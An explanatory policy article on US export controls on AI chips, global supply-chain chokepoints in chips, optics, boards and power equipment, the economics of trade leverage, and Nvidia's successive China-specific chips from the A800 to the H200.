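# Export controls on AI chips and supply-chain chokepoints in optics, circuit boards and power transformers

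## How AI hardware is made and how US chip controls work

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and it widened them in October 2023, December 2024 and November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. These controls can limit China's access because firms in the United States and a handful of allied countries do most of the hard steps in making an AI chip.

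The United States also depends on China. American companies are rapidly building data centres, which need refined minerals, circuit boards, optical parts and electrical equipment, and much of this comes from China. Each government therefore has authority over some chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain with so few suppliers that a government can deny the product to others.

### One server, from design to power supply

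Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps across many countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These steps and the work that turns a chip into a running server fall into eight stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who leads in 2026 | Stronger hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out the processor with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) | US |
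| Fabrication | A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) | US and allies |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory feeds data to the processor | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | US and allies |
| Packaging | A packager joins processor and memory in one unit | TSMC | US and allies |
| Circuit board | A layered board carries signals and power between chips | Chinese and Taiwanese makers | China, in part |
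| Server assembly | Contract manufacturers put the machine together | Taiwanese firms, with plants in Mexico, Taiwan and Vietnam | US and partners |
| Optical links | Small modules turn electrical signals into light and back | InnoLight, Eoptolink (China) | China |
| Power | Transformers, switchgear and batteries deliver electricity | Mixed; China in batteries | China in batteries, otherwise neither |

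US control is strongest in chip design. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI processors and pay other companies to make them. Like their American counterparts, Chinese chip designers have relied on electronic design automation software to lay out modern chips, and have often licensed ready-made blocks of circuitry. In January 2021, Khan listed both among the inputs that only the United States and its allies could supply. Chinese firms have had almost six years since then to work on alternatives.

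The contract manufacturer is usually TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. It took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover every kind of chip, so they probably understate TSMC's weight in AI. SMIC's growth that quarter came from parts for PCs and notebooks and from the minor chips that surround an AI processor, while AI processors themselves kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines fully booked (a smaller number marks a newer generation). Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This changes little for export control,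 since Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean.

The machines inside the factory are a deeper chokepoint. Lithography tools use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, all come from the Dutch company ASML. Khan put these tools, the older immersion type, and the stencils and light-sensitive coatings used with them in the same allied-only class. The United States cannot close this chokepoint alone, and had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls into line with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). China has leverage further upstream, where it has used export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, all of which advanced manufacturing needs.

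A fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data, so designers place HBM right beside it. Nvidia's H100, which is no longer new but is still the usual reference point for the controls, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia. Three firms make nearly all HBM. SK hynix had about 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

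China's main contender is CXMT. Its share of all revenue from DRAM, the wider family of memory to which HBM belongs, fell from 10% in the second quarter to 9% in the third, according to Counterpoint research figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). That share is a weak guide to CXMT's position in HBM, which also requires a maker to stack memory chips and wire them together vertically. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026) found that Chinese suppliers lack enough of the equipment they would need to expand. Supply is also tight for buyers on good terms with Washington, and Counterpoint expects no major new memory factories to start production before 2028.

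The processor and memory are then packaged as one unit. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a thin layer that wires them together. Zeng (2026) reports in *Foundry 2.0*, written for the research firm IDC, that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its 3-nanometre lines, and that some packaging orders are going to other firms. Packaging may also offer a way around the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that a firm without access to the newest fabrication can recover some of the lost performance by grouping several older-generation chips in one package.

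After packaging, production depends more on China. The finished unit goes onto a printed circuit board. Chinese manufacturers such as Victory Giant and WUS make many of the boards in AI servers, and Taiwanese firms are the main alternative. Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn then add cooling and power supplies and finish assembling the server.

Assembly has largely left China, at least for the American market. China supplied 51% of US imports in the relevant customs category in 2020 and 4% in 2025, when Mexico supplied 36%, Taiwan 34% and Vietnam 14%. These figures are trade data cited in *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs. The category includes laptops and other computers as well as servers, and customs officers record where the last substantial work happened, so a server from Mexico can still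 contain a Chinese board.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. At the speeds involved, copper cable works only over short distances. For longer links, operators use optical fibre with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back. Chinese companies make most of these transceivers, but some of the factories that make the chips inside them are outside China. TrendForce attributes the recent growth of Tower, an Israeli contract chipmaker, to amplifier, driver and light-handling chips for AI transceivers. The American firm GlobalFoundries also makes amplifiers and drivers.

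The last requirement is electricity. One H100 can draw 700 watts, so a server with eight needs up to 5,600 watts for the processors alone. Transformers step down the grid's voltage, switchgear distributes the current safely through the building, and batteries smooth sudden changes in load and cover interruptions. By the Coalition's count, Mexico supplied 40% of US switchgear imports in 2025 and China only 6%. Transformers come from several countries, including China.

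For batteries, by contrast, China supplied 59% of US lithium-ion imports that year, a figure that includes car batteries. It also makes 99% of the world's cathode (positive electrode) material for lithium iron phosphate cells, the type preferred for data centres and grid storage. An American company that assembles these batteries in Michigan still needs cathode material, and there is no large producer outside China.

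### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

Several of the strongest chokepoints are outside the United States and controlled by foreign companies, including TSMC and SK hynix. US law applies to them through a few connected tools.

US chip controls are based on a licence requirement. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology with exact technical descriptions, and companies must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to certain places or buyers. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. Each requirement comes with a review policy that officials follow when judging applications. For advanced chips, the October 2023 rule in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), set a presumption of approval for a range of countries without a US arms embargo,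 unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an embargoed country. Other rules set a presumption of denial or leave officials to decide case by case. A licence requirement can therefore be a formality or close to a ban, and a government can make it stricter or looser without changing the list of goods.

The controls also include licence exceptions, which are standing permissions with conditions. One exception in the 2023 rule let companies ship certain less powerful chips to China if they gave BIS 25 days' notice and BIS did not object.

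Country Group D:5 is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The rules name Macau separately. The chip controls apply based on both the shipment's destination and the buyer's home country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from BIS, restates that anyone supplying advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence. This requirement covers sales to a Beijing firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

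The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to foreign-made goods that never enter the United States. The rule has several versions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) distinguishes by three criteria. The first is whether American technology or software went into the product, or into the factory or major equipment that made it. The second is whether the rule covers that kind of product, and the third is whether the rule covers its destination, user or use. If a product meets all three, US export law applies as though it had been shipped from the United States.

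US law can cover a processor that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if no American firm sells it and it never passes through an American port, because the factory uses equipment built on American technology. BIS applied this reasoning to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, when it extended the rule to any firm using US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. The version for advanced computing chips now applies to destinations worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster.

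Whether a shipment that comes under US law needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. The foreign direct product rule is still very important because it lets Washington use chokepoints in Taiwan and Korea. Each use of the rule gives factories abroad a reason to try to do without American tools and software, and its reach would shrink if they succeeded.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. As the Congressional Research Service described the rules in September 2025, a listing covered only the named firm and its named subsidiaries. This is a weakness because companies can restructure faster than BIS updates the list. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium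 in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and technology into it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

### How the rules measure a chip

Controls on AI chips need a number that separates a data-centre processor from the chip in a laptop. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

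MacTOPS is the maximum number of calculations of the form D = A × B + C, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. These calculations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Manufacturers usually count the same way, so their advertised rates already include the 2 and only need to be multiplied by the bit length. Bit length is the size of the largest number that goes into the multiplication, commonly 8 or 16 bits. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

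For the H100 in its large-server version, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. A datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the starred figures assume "sparsity" and fall by half without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a set pattern. BIS ignores the shortcut and counts dense arithmetic only, which leaves 1,979 trillion operations a second:

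1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit calculation gives about the same TPP, since the dense rate halves to about 990 trillion operations a second while the bit length doubles. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 4,288, which is not used because it is lower. An H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule controlled a chip on computing power alone. TPP adds up across chips, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of roughly 127,000.

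Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of its logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute), counting only dies made with three-dimensional transistors. Neither measure includes memory or the speed of links between chips, and two processors with the same TPP can perform very differently in a data centre.

### Export controls, import bans and tariffs

Governments in this dispute also restrict imports, and each kind of restriction affects different people. An export control keeps a product from foreign buyers, but the home industry loses sales. An import ban stops domestic buyers from getting a foreign product, so they must find another source or do without. A tariff leaves the product legal but taxes it at the border. The importer pays the tax first, then tries to pass the cost to the supplier or the customer.

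Tariffs can move a supply chain out of China without moving it to the United States. Combined US rates on Chinese servers and computing equipment passed 100% in April 2025. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which supports tariffs, credits them and chip controls with shifting server assembly out of China, but it also reports that the United States still imports more than 95% of its servers.

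These tools are easy to combine. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations for the foreign parties involved. China runs its own export controls through its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), and like the US controls, these can cover knowledge as well as goods. In July 2025, MOFCOM restricted exports of the technology for making lithium iron phosphate cathodes, but not exports of the material itself.

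A US tax on exports would be much harder to defend, because the Constitution forbids federal taxes and duties on exports and a separate statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both provisions in discussing an August 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

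## When dependence on a supplier becomes leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another state's decisions by threatening to cut off something it needs. Most trade gives a government little leverage, because a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another. A government has leverage only when the buyer cannot easily switch and the government has the legal power to make the supplier stop selling.

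### Networks with a few hubs

*Weaponised Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of how dependence becomes leverage. They argue that global trade often concentrates power, although many scholars had expected it to spread power by making every country depend on many others. Large scale lowers costs, and some services become more useful as more people join them, so businesses choose the partner that already has the most connections. Money, goods and information end up flowing through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it against other countries.

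Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It had about 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. A government with power over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

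A government can use a hub in either way only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can give companies orders. Where several states share the hubs, they have to act together. The United States could collect huge amounts of internet traffic because so much of it crossed American networks, but it had no institution that could make internet companies cut off other countries. The European Union has SWIFT on its territory, but its financial regulation is so fragmented that it could use SWIFT for sanctions only when all its members agreed. Some markets have no hub, such as oil, which has too many sellers for any one government to control access.

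The United States meets both conditions for AI chips. The hubs are few, the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to those in Taiwan and South Korea, and BIS can grant or refuse licences. Officials also learn from licence applications who is buying what, which gives the United States a modest panopticon effect. China's position is legally simpler because many of its hubs are refineries and factories on its own soil. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* describes the United States in 2025 as learning what it is like to have its own methods used against it. China's rare-earth controls that year threatened to shut down American car production, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence*.

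### What it costs to lose a supplier

Farrell and Newman explain when coercion is possible, but their account gives no way to calculate how much a cut-off would hurt. Economists have a standard formula for this. Suppose a company buys one kind of input from several suppliers whose versions differ somewhat. Let *w* be the share of its spending on that input that goes to suppliers a foreign government can cut off. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch. At σ = 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's leads buyers to reduce their relative purchases from it by about 5%. If the government cuts off its suppliers, the buyer's cost for that input multiplies by:

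(1 − w)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula comes from how a constant-elasticity model calculates the cost of a mix of inputs. The model adds up one term for each supplier, based on its price and usefulness, and raises the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of the sum, so removing suppliers with a combined share *w* leaves 1 − *w* of the sum. Raising 1 − *w* to the same power gives the factor by which the cost rises. The formula works only for σ above 1.

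For w = 0.6 and σ = 2, the calculation is 0.4^(−1) = 2.5. At σ = 5 it is 0.4^(−1/4), or about 1.26.

| Share of spending lost | Cost multiplies by, at σ = 2 | Cost multiplies by, at σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |

A supplier's market share alone is a poor measure of its leverage, because leverage also depends on how easily buyers can switch. Buyers who lose 90% of their supply but can easily switch suffer less harm than buyers who lose 60% and would find switching hard.

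Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive the same expression for the price of a basket of foreign inputs after a dominant country withholds the inputs it controls. The multiplier applies only to that basket, not to the buyer's total spending. In the simplest version of their model, the buyer shifts to other inputs, so if the basket is 5% of total spending, a tenfold rise in its price raises total costs by only about 12%. The buyer can also turn to domestic suppliers, though the model treats these as poorer substitutes.

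They set σ at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, based on earlier trade research. With those values, losing 90% of foreign supply raises the basket's cost by 58% for goods and to about 19 times its original level for finance. This helps explain their finding that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's comes from manufacturing. They also warn that broad categories can hide narrower inputs, such as rare earths, where China's share may be very high.

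Under the formula, leverage also rises steeply as a country approaches a monopoly. At σ = 2, the cost multiplier is 6.7 for a country that controls 85% of supply and 20 for one that controls 95%. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, concludes that an alternative supplier with even 10% of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure.

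That conclusion is less reassuring for AI hardware. The United States and China are very large buyers, and a supplier with 10% of the market may be unable to serve either of them. The model assumes that the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices, which is reasonable for a small buyer but not for a country that buys much of the world's output. It also describes the medium run, after buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. Switching is much harder in the first months of a cut-off, because a data-centre operator cannot use parts from a factory that has not been built or has not passed its tests. The formula therefore probably understates the cost in those months, when a threat is most frightening.

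The harm a cut-off would do also limits what a government can demand. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats power as the largest sacrifice a target would make to avoid the punishment. The target will refuse a demand that would hurt it more than the cut-off. This limit applies to coercion, where the target can end the harm by giving in. Many export controls are instead meant to deny a rival something, whatever it offers in return, and they succeed to the extent that they slow the rival down.

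### Why a cheap part can idle a whole cluster

Maggiori's lecture slides *Geoeconomics* (2026) give a short version of the measure. The loss is proportional to the input's share of the target's total spending, multiplied by 1/(σ − 1) and by −log(1 − w). By this measure, a government gets little leverage from a cheap part even if it controls nearly all the supply.

This is reasonable when a buyer can use less of one input and more of another. An AI cluster, the large group of connected machines that trains or runs a model, offers much less room for that. An extra processor cannot do the job of a missing transceiver or transformer. The operator needs every kind of part in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one sets the usable capacity:

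usable capacity = the smallest value, across all parts, of (supply of the part ÷ amount needed per processor)

Suppose an operator plans a cluster of 100,000 processors and has received all of them, but has only enough circuit boards for 90,000, electrical equipment for 80,000 and transceivers for 60,000. It can run only 60,000 processors. If transceivers make up 5% of the cluster's cost, the missing ones are worth 2% of the budget but leave 40% of the processors idle.

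In Clayton and colleagues' 2025 paper, losing any one input stops production completely if the elasticity of substitution between inputs (σ) is 1 or less, though the paper mostly studies cases where σ is higher. In AI hardware, replacing one kind of part with another is nearly impossible, but replacing one company's transceiver with another company's may be fairly easy. A foreign government has leverage only if both kinds of substitution are hard.

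With fixed proportions, the buyer cannot use less of a part when its price rises. If a part that makes up 5% of the cost becomes ten times as expensive, total costs therefore rise by 45%, rather than the 12% calculated earlier.

A low price helps the buyer too. An operator with thousands of idle processors can afford to pay many times the usual price for the missing part and outbid customers in other industries. Stockpiling is also cheap, since a year's supply of a part that makes up 5% of hardware costs takes 5% of a year's hardware budget. The supplier's leverage is greatest when factories worldwide are already at full capacity, because paying more cannot quickly increase production.

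### When market share misleads

The political scientist Mark Dallas argues that American officials rely too much on market share when they judge a chokepoint. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, he says a high share gives real control only if the chokepoint is part of a linear supply chain and the rival needs the final product for its strategic aim. In a linear chain, each step feeds the next and there is no other route to the product. If a company can redesign the product, or reach the same goal with a different one, the chokepoint may be what Dallas calls a "mirage".

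Dallas compares two Chinese companies that depended heavily on American technology. Huawei designed its own chips using software, and American firms or technology accounted for over 90% of the market for that software. SMIC's chipmaking equipment included deposition machines, which lay down thin films of material on a wafer. American firms held about 90% of the market for several types of these machines. The US government put both companies on the Entity List and later tightened the rules for each.

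Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, from 891 billion to 636 billion yuan. SMIC's quarterly revenue, by contrast, more than doubled, from 5.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2019 to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2022. Dallas attributes much of the difference to the kind of product each company bought. A supplier can end a software licence at once, but machines already installed in a factory keep working. SMIC used its machines to make more advanced chips, at low efficiency, for Chinese customers that could no longer buy abroad.

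Huawei and SMIC are only loosely comparable, because Huawei lost access to finished chips as well as software, and SMIC benefited from state support and a worldwide chip shortage. But the comparison does show that two companies can suffer very different harm even when American suppliers hold similar shares of the markets they buy from, partly because one already owns what it needs to keep operating.

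Advanced chipmaking comes fairly close to Dallas's linear chain because the most advanced lithography tools still have no good substitute. The second condition holds less well, because Chinese AI developers can get some of the computing power they need by using larger numbers of less advanced chips or by renting machines abroad.

### What happened to the Cold War controls

The United States has tried to hold back a rival's technology before. From 1949 to 1994, it worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal group that met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with the current controls on China, finds that CoCom's problems grew over time.

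The Cold War export control lists kept expanding. Officials set out to restrict a narrow set of military goods, but civilian industry also supports an army. In 1976 the Bucy Report, an influential American study, argued for controlling design and manufacturing knowledge as well as products. It applied this reasoning even to ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The current controls have also expanded. By Dallas's count, the United States had put more than 800 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and a related watch list since 1997, over 80% of them from 2018 onwards.

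The Soviet Union also obtained much of what CoCom tried to deny it, through smuggling, spying and purchases in other countries. In the best-known case, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold it advanced milling machines. American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and an investigation traced the quieter propellers to these machines. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington imposed its own controls on companies in allied countries, which caused serious disputes with its allies.

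CoCom's effect is hard to measure. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. He had an interest in a favourable estimate, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's failure to make good use of the technology it obtained.

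China is much better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, which suggests that controls like those of CoCom, the Western export-control body during the Cold War, would delay it for less time. China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not, because Western industry depends on Chinese parts and materials. On the other hand, a delay of even two years may matter more in AI than it did in Cold War electronics, because AI moves so fast. Modern chipmaking also depends on fewer suppliers than most of the goods on CoCom's lists did.

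### Why leverage fades after use

Before a cut-off, a company has little reason to pay extra for a second supplier, because the danger seems remote and competitors who buy from the cheapest source will have lower costs. Afterwards, managers and governments expect another cut-off, and a second supplier starts to seem worth paying for. A fairly small shift away from the dominant country can make a large difference. At σ = 2, reducing its share from 90% to 80% halves the cost multiplier, from ten to five.

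Threats alone can push a country to reduce its dependence. Western talk of cutting Russia off from SWIFT in 2014 encouraged Moscow to build its own payment system and connect to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much broader financial sanctions after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Farrell and Newman see a similar reaction in China, where the American decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE appears to have made the government rethink its reliance on foreign chips.

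Earnings calls and analysts' reports provide broader evidence. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger analysed them with language models and found that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home. The higher spending shows that the controls changed what these firms were trying to build, though it does not prove that they found good substitutes.

Diversification can be slow, and it can reverse. A new supplier usually starts small and has high costs. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country such as China can gain power by subsidising its exports, because low prices stop foreign competitors from reaching an efficient size. Once the dominant supplier starts selling again, buyers may go back to it and leave the new producers without customers.

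A government can make its leverage last longer by using it sparingly. Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant country may even gain by committing to limits, since other countries then have less reason to build costly alternatives. That commitment is hard to make believable once the government has cut off supply, because buyers have seen what it is willing to do.

### Five questions for judging leverage

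Five questions help to judge how much leverage a government has in a particular case.

1. **Share:** How much of the supply can the government cut off? The relevant figure is for the exact part at the quality the buyer needs, since a broad product category can hide a near-monopoly. Allies' suppliers count only if the allies will join in.
2. **Substitution time:** How long would the buyer need to replace the lost supply at the required volume and quality? This includes the time to build factories, obtain their equipment and test the new parts.
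3. **Stocks:** How long can the buyer keep going with what it already has? A buyer with four months of stock and a substitution time of fourteen months faces ten months of shortage. Installed machines that keep working, like SMIC's, have a similar effect.
4. **Legal reach:** Can the government actually make the supplier stop? It has the most control over factories at home. For factories abroad, it needs a rule that foreign companies will obey, or the help of another government.
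5. **Harm to the side that cuts supply:** How much would the government's own companies lose in sales, and how could the target retaliate? Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, include retaliation in their measure of leverage, so a country that depends just as heavily on its target gains little from a threat. High costs at home also make a threat harder to believe, although Clayton and colleagues note that a government may carry out a costly one to convince its next target.

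## US limits on chip sales to China, from the H100 to the H200

Nvidia designs the AI chips that Chinese companies most want, and since 2022 the US government has decided which of them the company may sell in China. Officials have set four different limits. Nvidia responded to those of October 2022 and October 2023 with new chips that fell just within the rules. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of one of those chips, the H20. Nine months later, it made it possible for Nvidia to sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power. By then the Chinese government was restricting purchases itself.

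### The first limit and the A800

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, or its successor, the H100. BIS made this a general rule in October. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate included traffic in both directions over every connection except those to memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule. BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

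The measure of computing power was bit length multiplied by trillions of operations a second. BIS replaced it with TPP a year later to give companies a clearer definition, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, but for Nvidia's chips the two give the same result. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's NVLink connections, which join Nvidia chips directly to one another, carry 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore only just reached both limits, and officials probably set them with that chip in mind.

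Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022. It does arithmetic as fast as the A100, but Nvidia cut its NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes a second. The connection to the rest of the server adds 64, for a total of 464, so the A800 needed no licence. Nvidia then made the H800 by cutting the H100's NVLink speed to the same 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 scores 15,832 on computing power, more than three times the limit, but its connections total only 528 gigabytes a second (400 + 128).

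Slower links between chips matter most in training and hardly affect a job that fits on one chip. The link limit made training in China more awkward and somewhat more expensive, but good engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a very strong model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, to move data, though an H100 would also have needed some units for this work.

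### Performance density and the H20

BIS closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the link limit and controlling chips on computing power alone. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at 15,832, both exceeded the 4,800 threshold and now needed licences. CSET notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

A limit on computing power alone has an obvious weakness, since a company could sell several small chips in place of one big one. BIS added performance density to prevent this, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert gives the thresholds for the upper level of control, and the trade publication Export Compliance Daily gives those for the lower level. A data-centre chip came under control if it met any one of four tests:

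| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

If a company split the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would have a third of the area, about 275 square millimetres instead of 826, so the density would stay at 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. The smaller chips would still need licences, because their TPP is above 1,600 and their density is above 5.92. Splitting the design into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,248, which is below every threshold. A buyer would then need about 13 of them to match one H100, along with extra wiring and power.

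Nvidia's answer was the H20. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing capacity disabled, and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is controlled only if its performance density is at least 3.2, and the H20's is lower.

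| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
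| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100 and restored the full NVLink speed. The 2023 rule did not measure either, so Nvidia no longer had a reason to cut NVLink speed.

Fast memory is valuable for running a model, as opposed to training it. To write each new token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 3,350 ÷ 70 = 48 times a second, and an H20 can read them at most 57 times. The H20 was meant to be a weak substitute for the H100, but it could produce text faster for a single user. An operator who serves many users at once can use each reading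 for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. Arithmetic speed usually matters most in training, where it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100.

### The H20 ban and the 15% deal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The government left the thresholds unchanged but sent Nvidia a notice covering the H20 and any other chip with the same memory speed, link speed or combination of the two. The 2023 formula had not included these features. The government cited the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

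Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy, according to its annual report.

In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and it issued the first ones in August. It wanted 15% of the revenue in return, which raised the constitutional doubts about export taxes. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

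Nvidia reports about $60 million of H20 revenue under those licences, and 15% of that is only $9 million. The large orders it had hoped for did not arrive in the quarter to October 2025, and the company blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, including a possible way to track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips.

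Chinese regulators also made a preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia over the weaker products it supplied to China to comply with US export controls, according to Game Industry Library (2026), which summarises Nvidia's annual report. Obeying American law therefore exposes Nvidia to penalties under Chinese law.

### Was the H20 traded for rare earths?

The July reversal came during trade talks in which the United States wanted China to release more rare-earth magnets. Lutnick told reporters on 15 July 2025 that the administration had included H20 sales in the trade deal covering the magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said the same day that the H20 had been a bargaining chip in the talks in Geneva and London.

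In June, however, Bessent had told Congress that there was no quid pro quo of chips for rare earths. In July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the United States had approved the sales on its own initiative.

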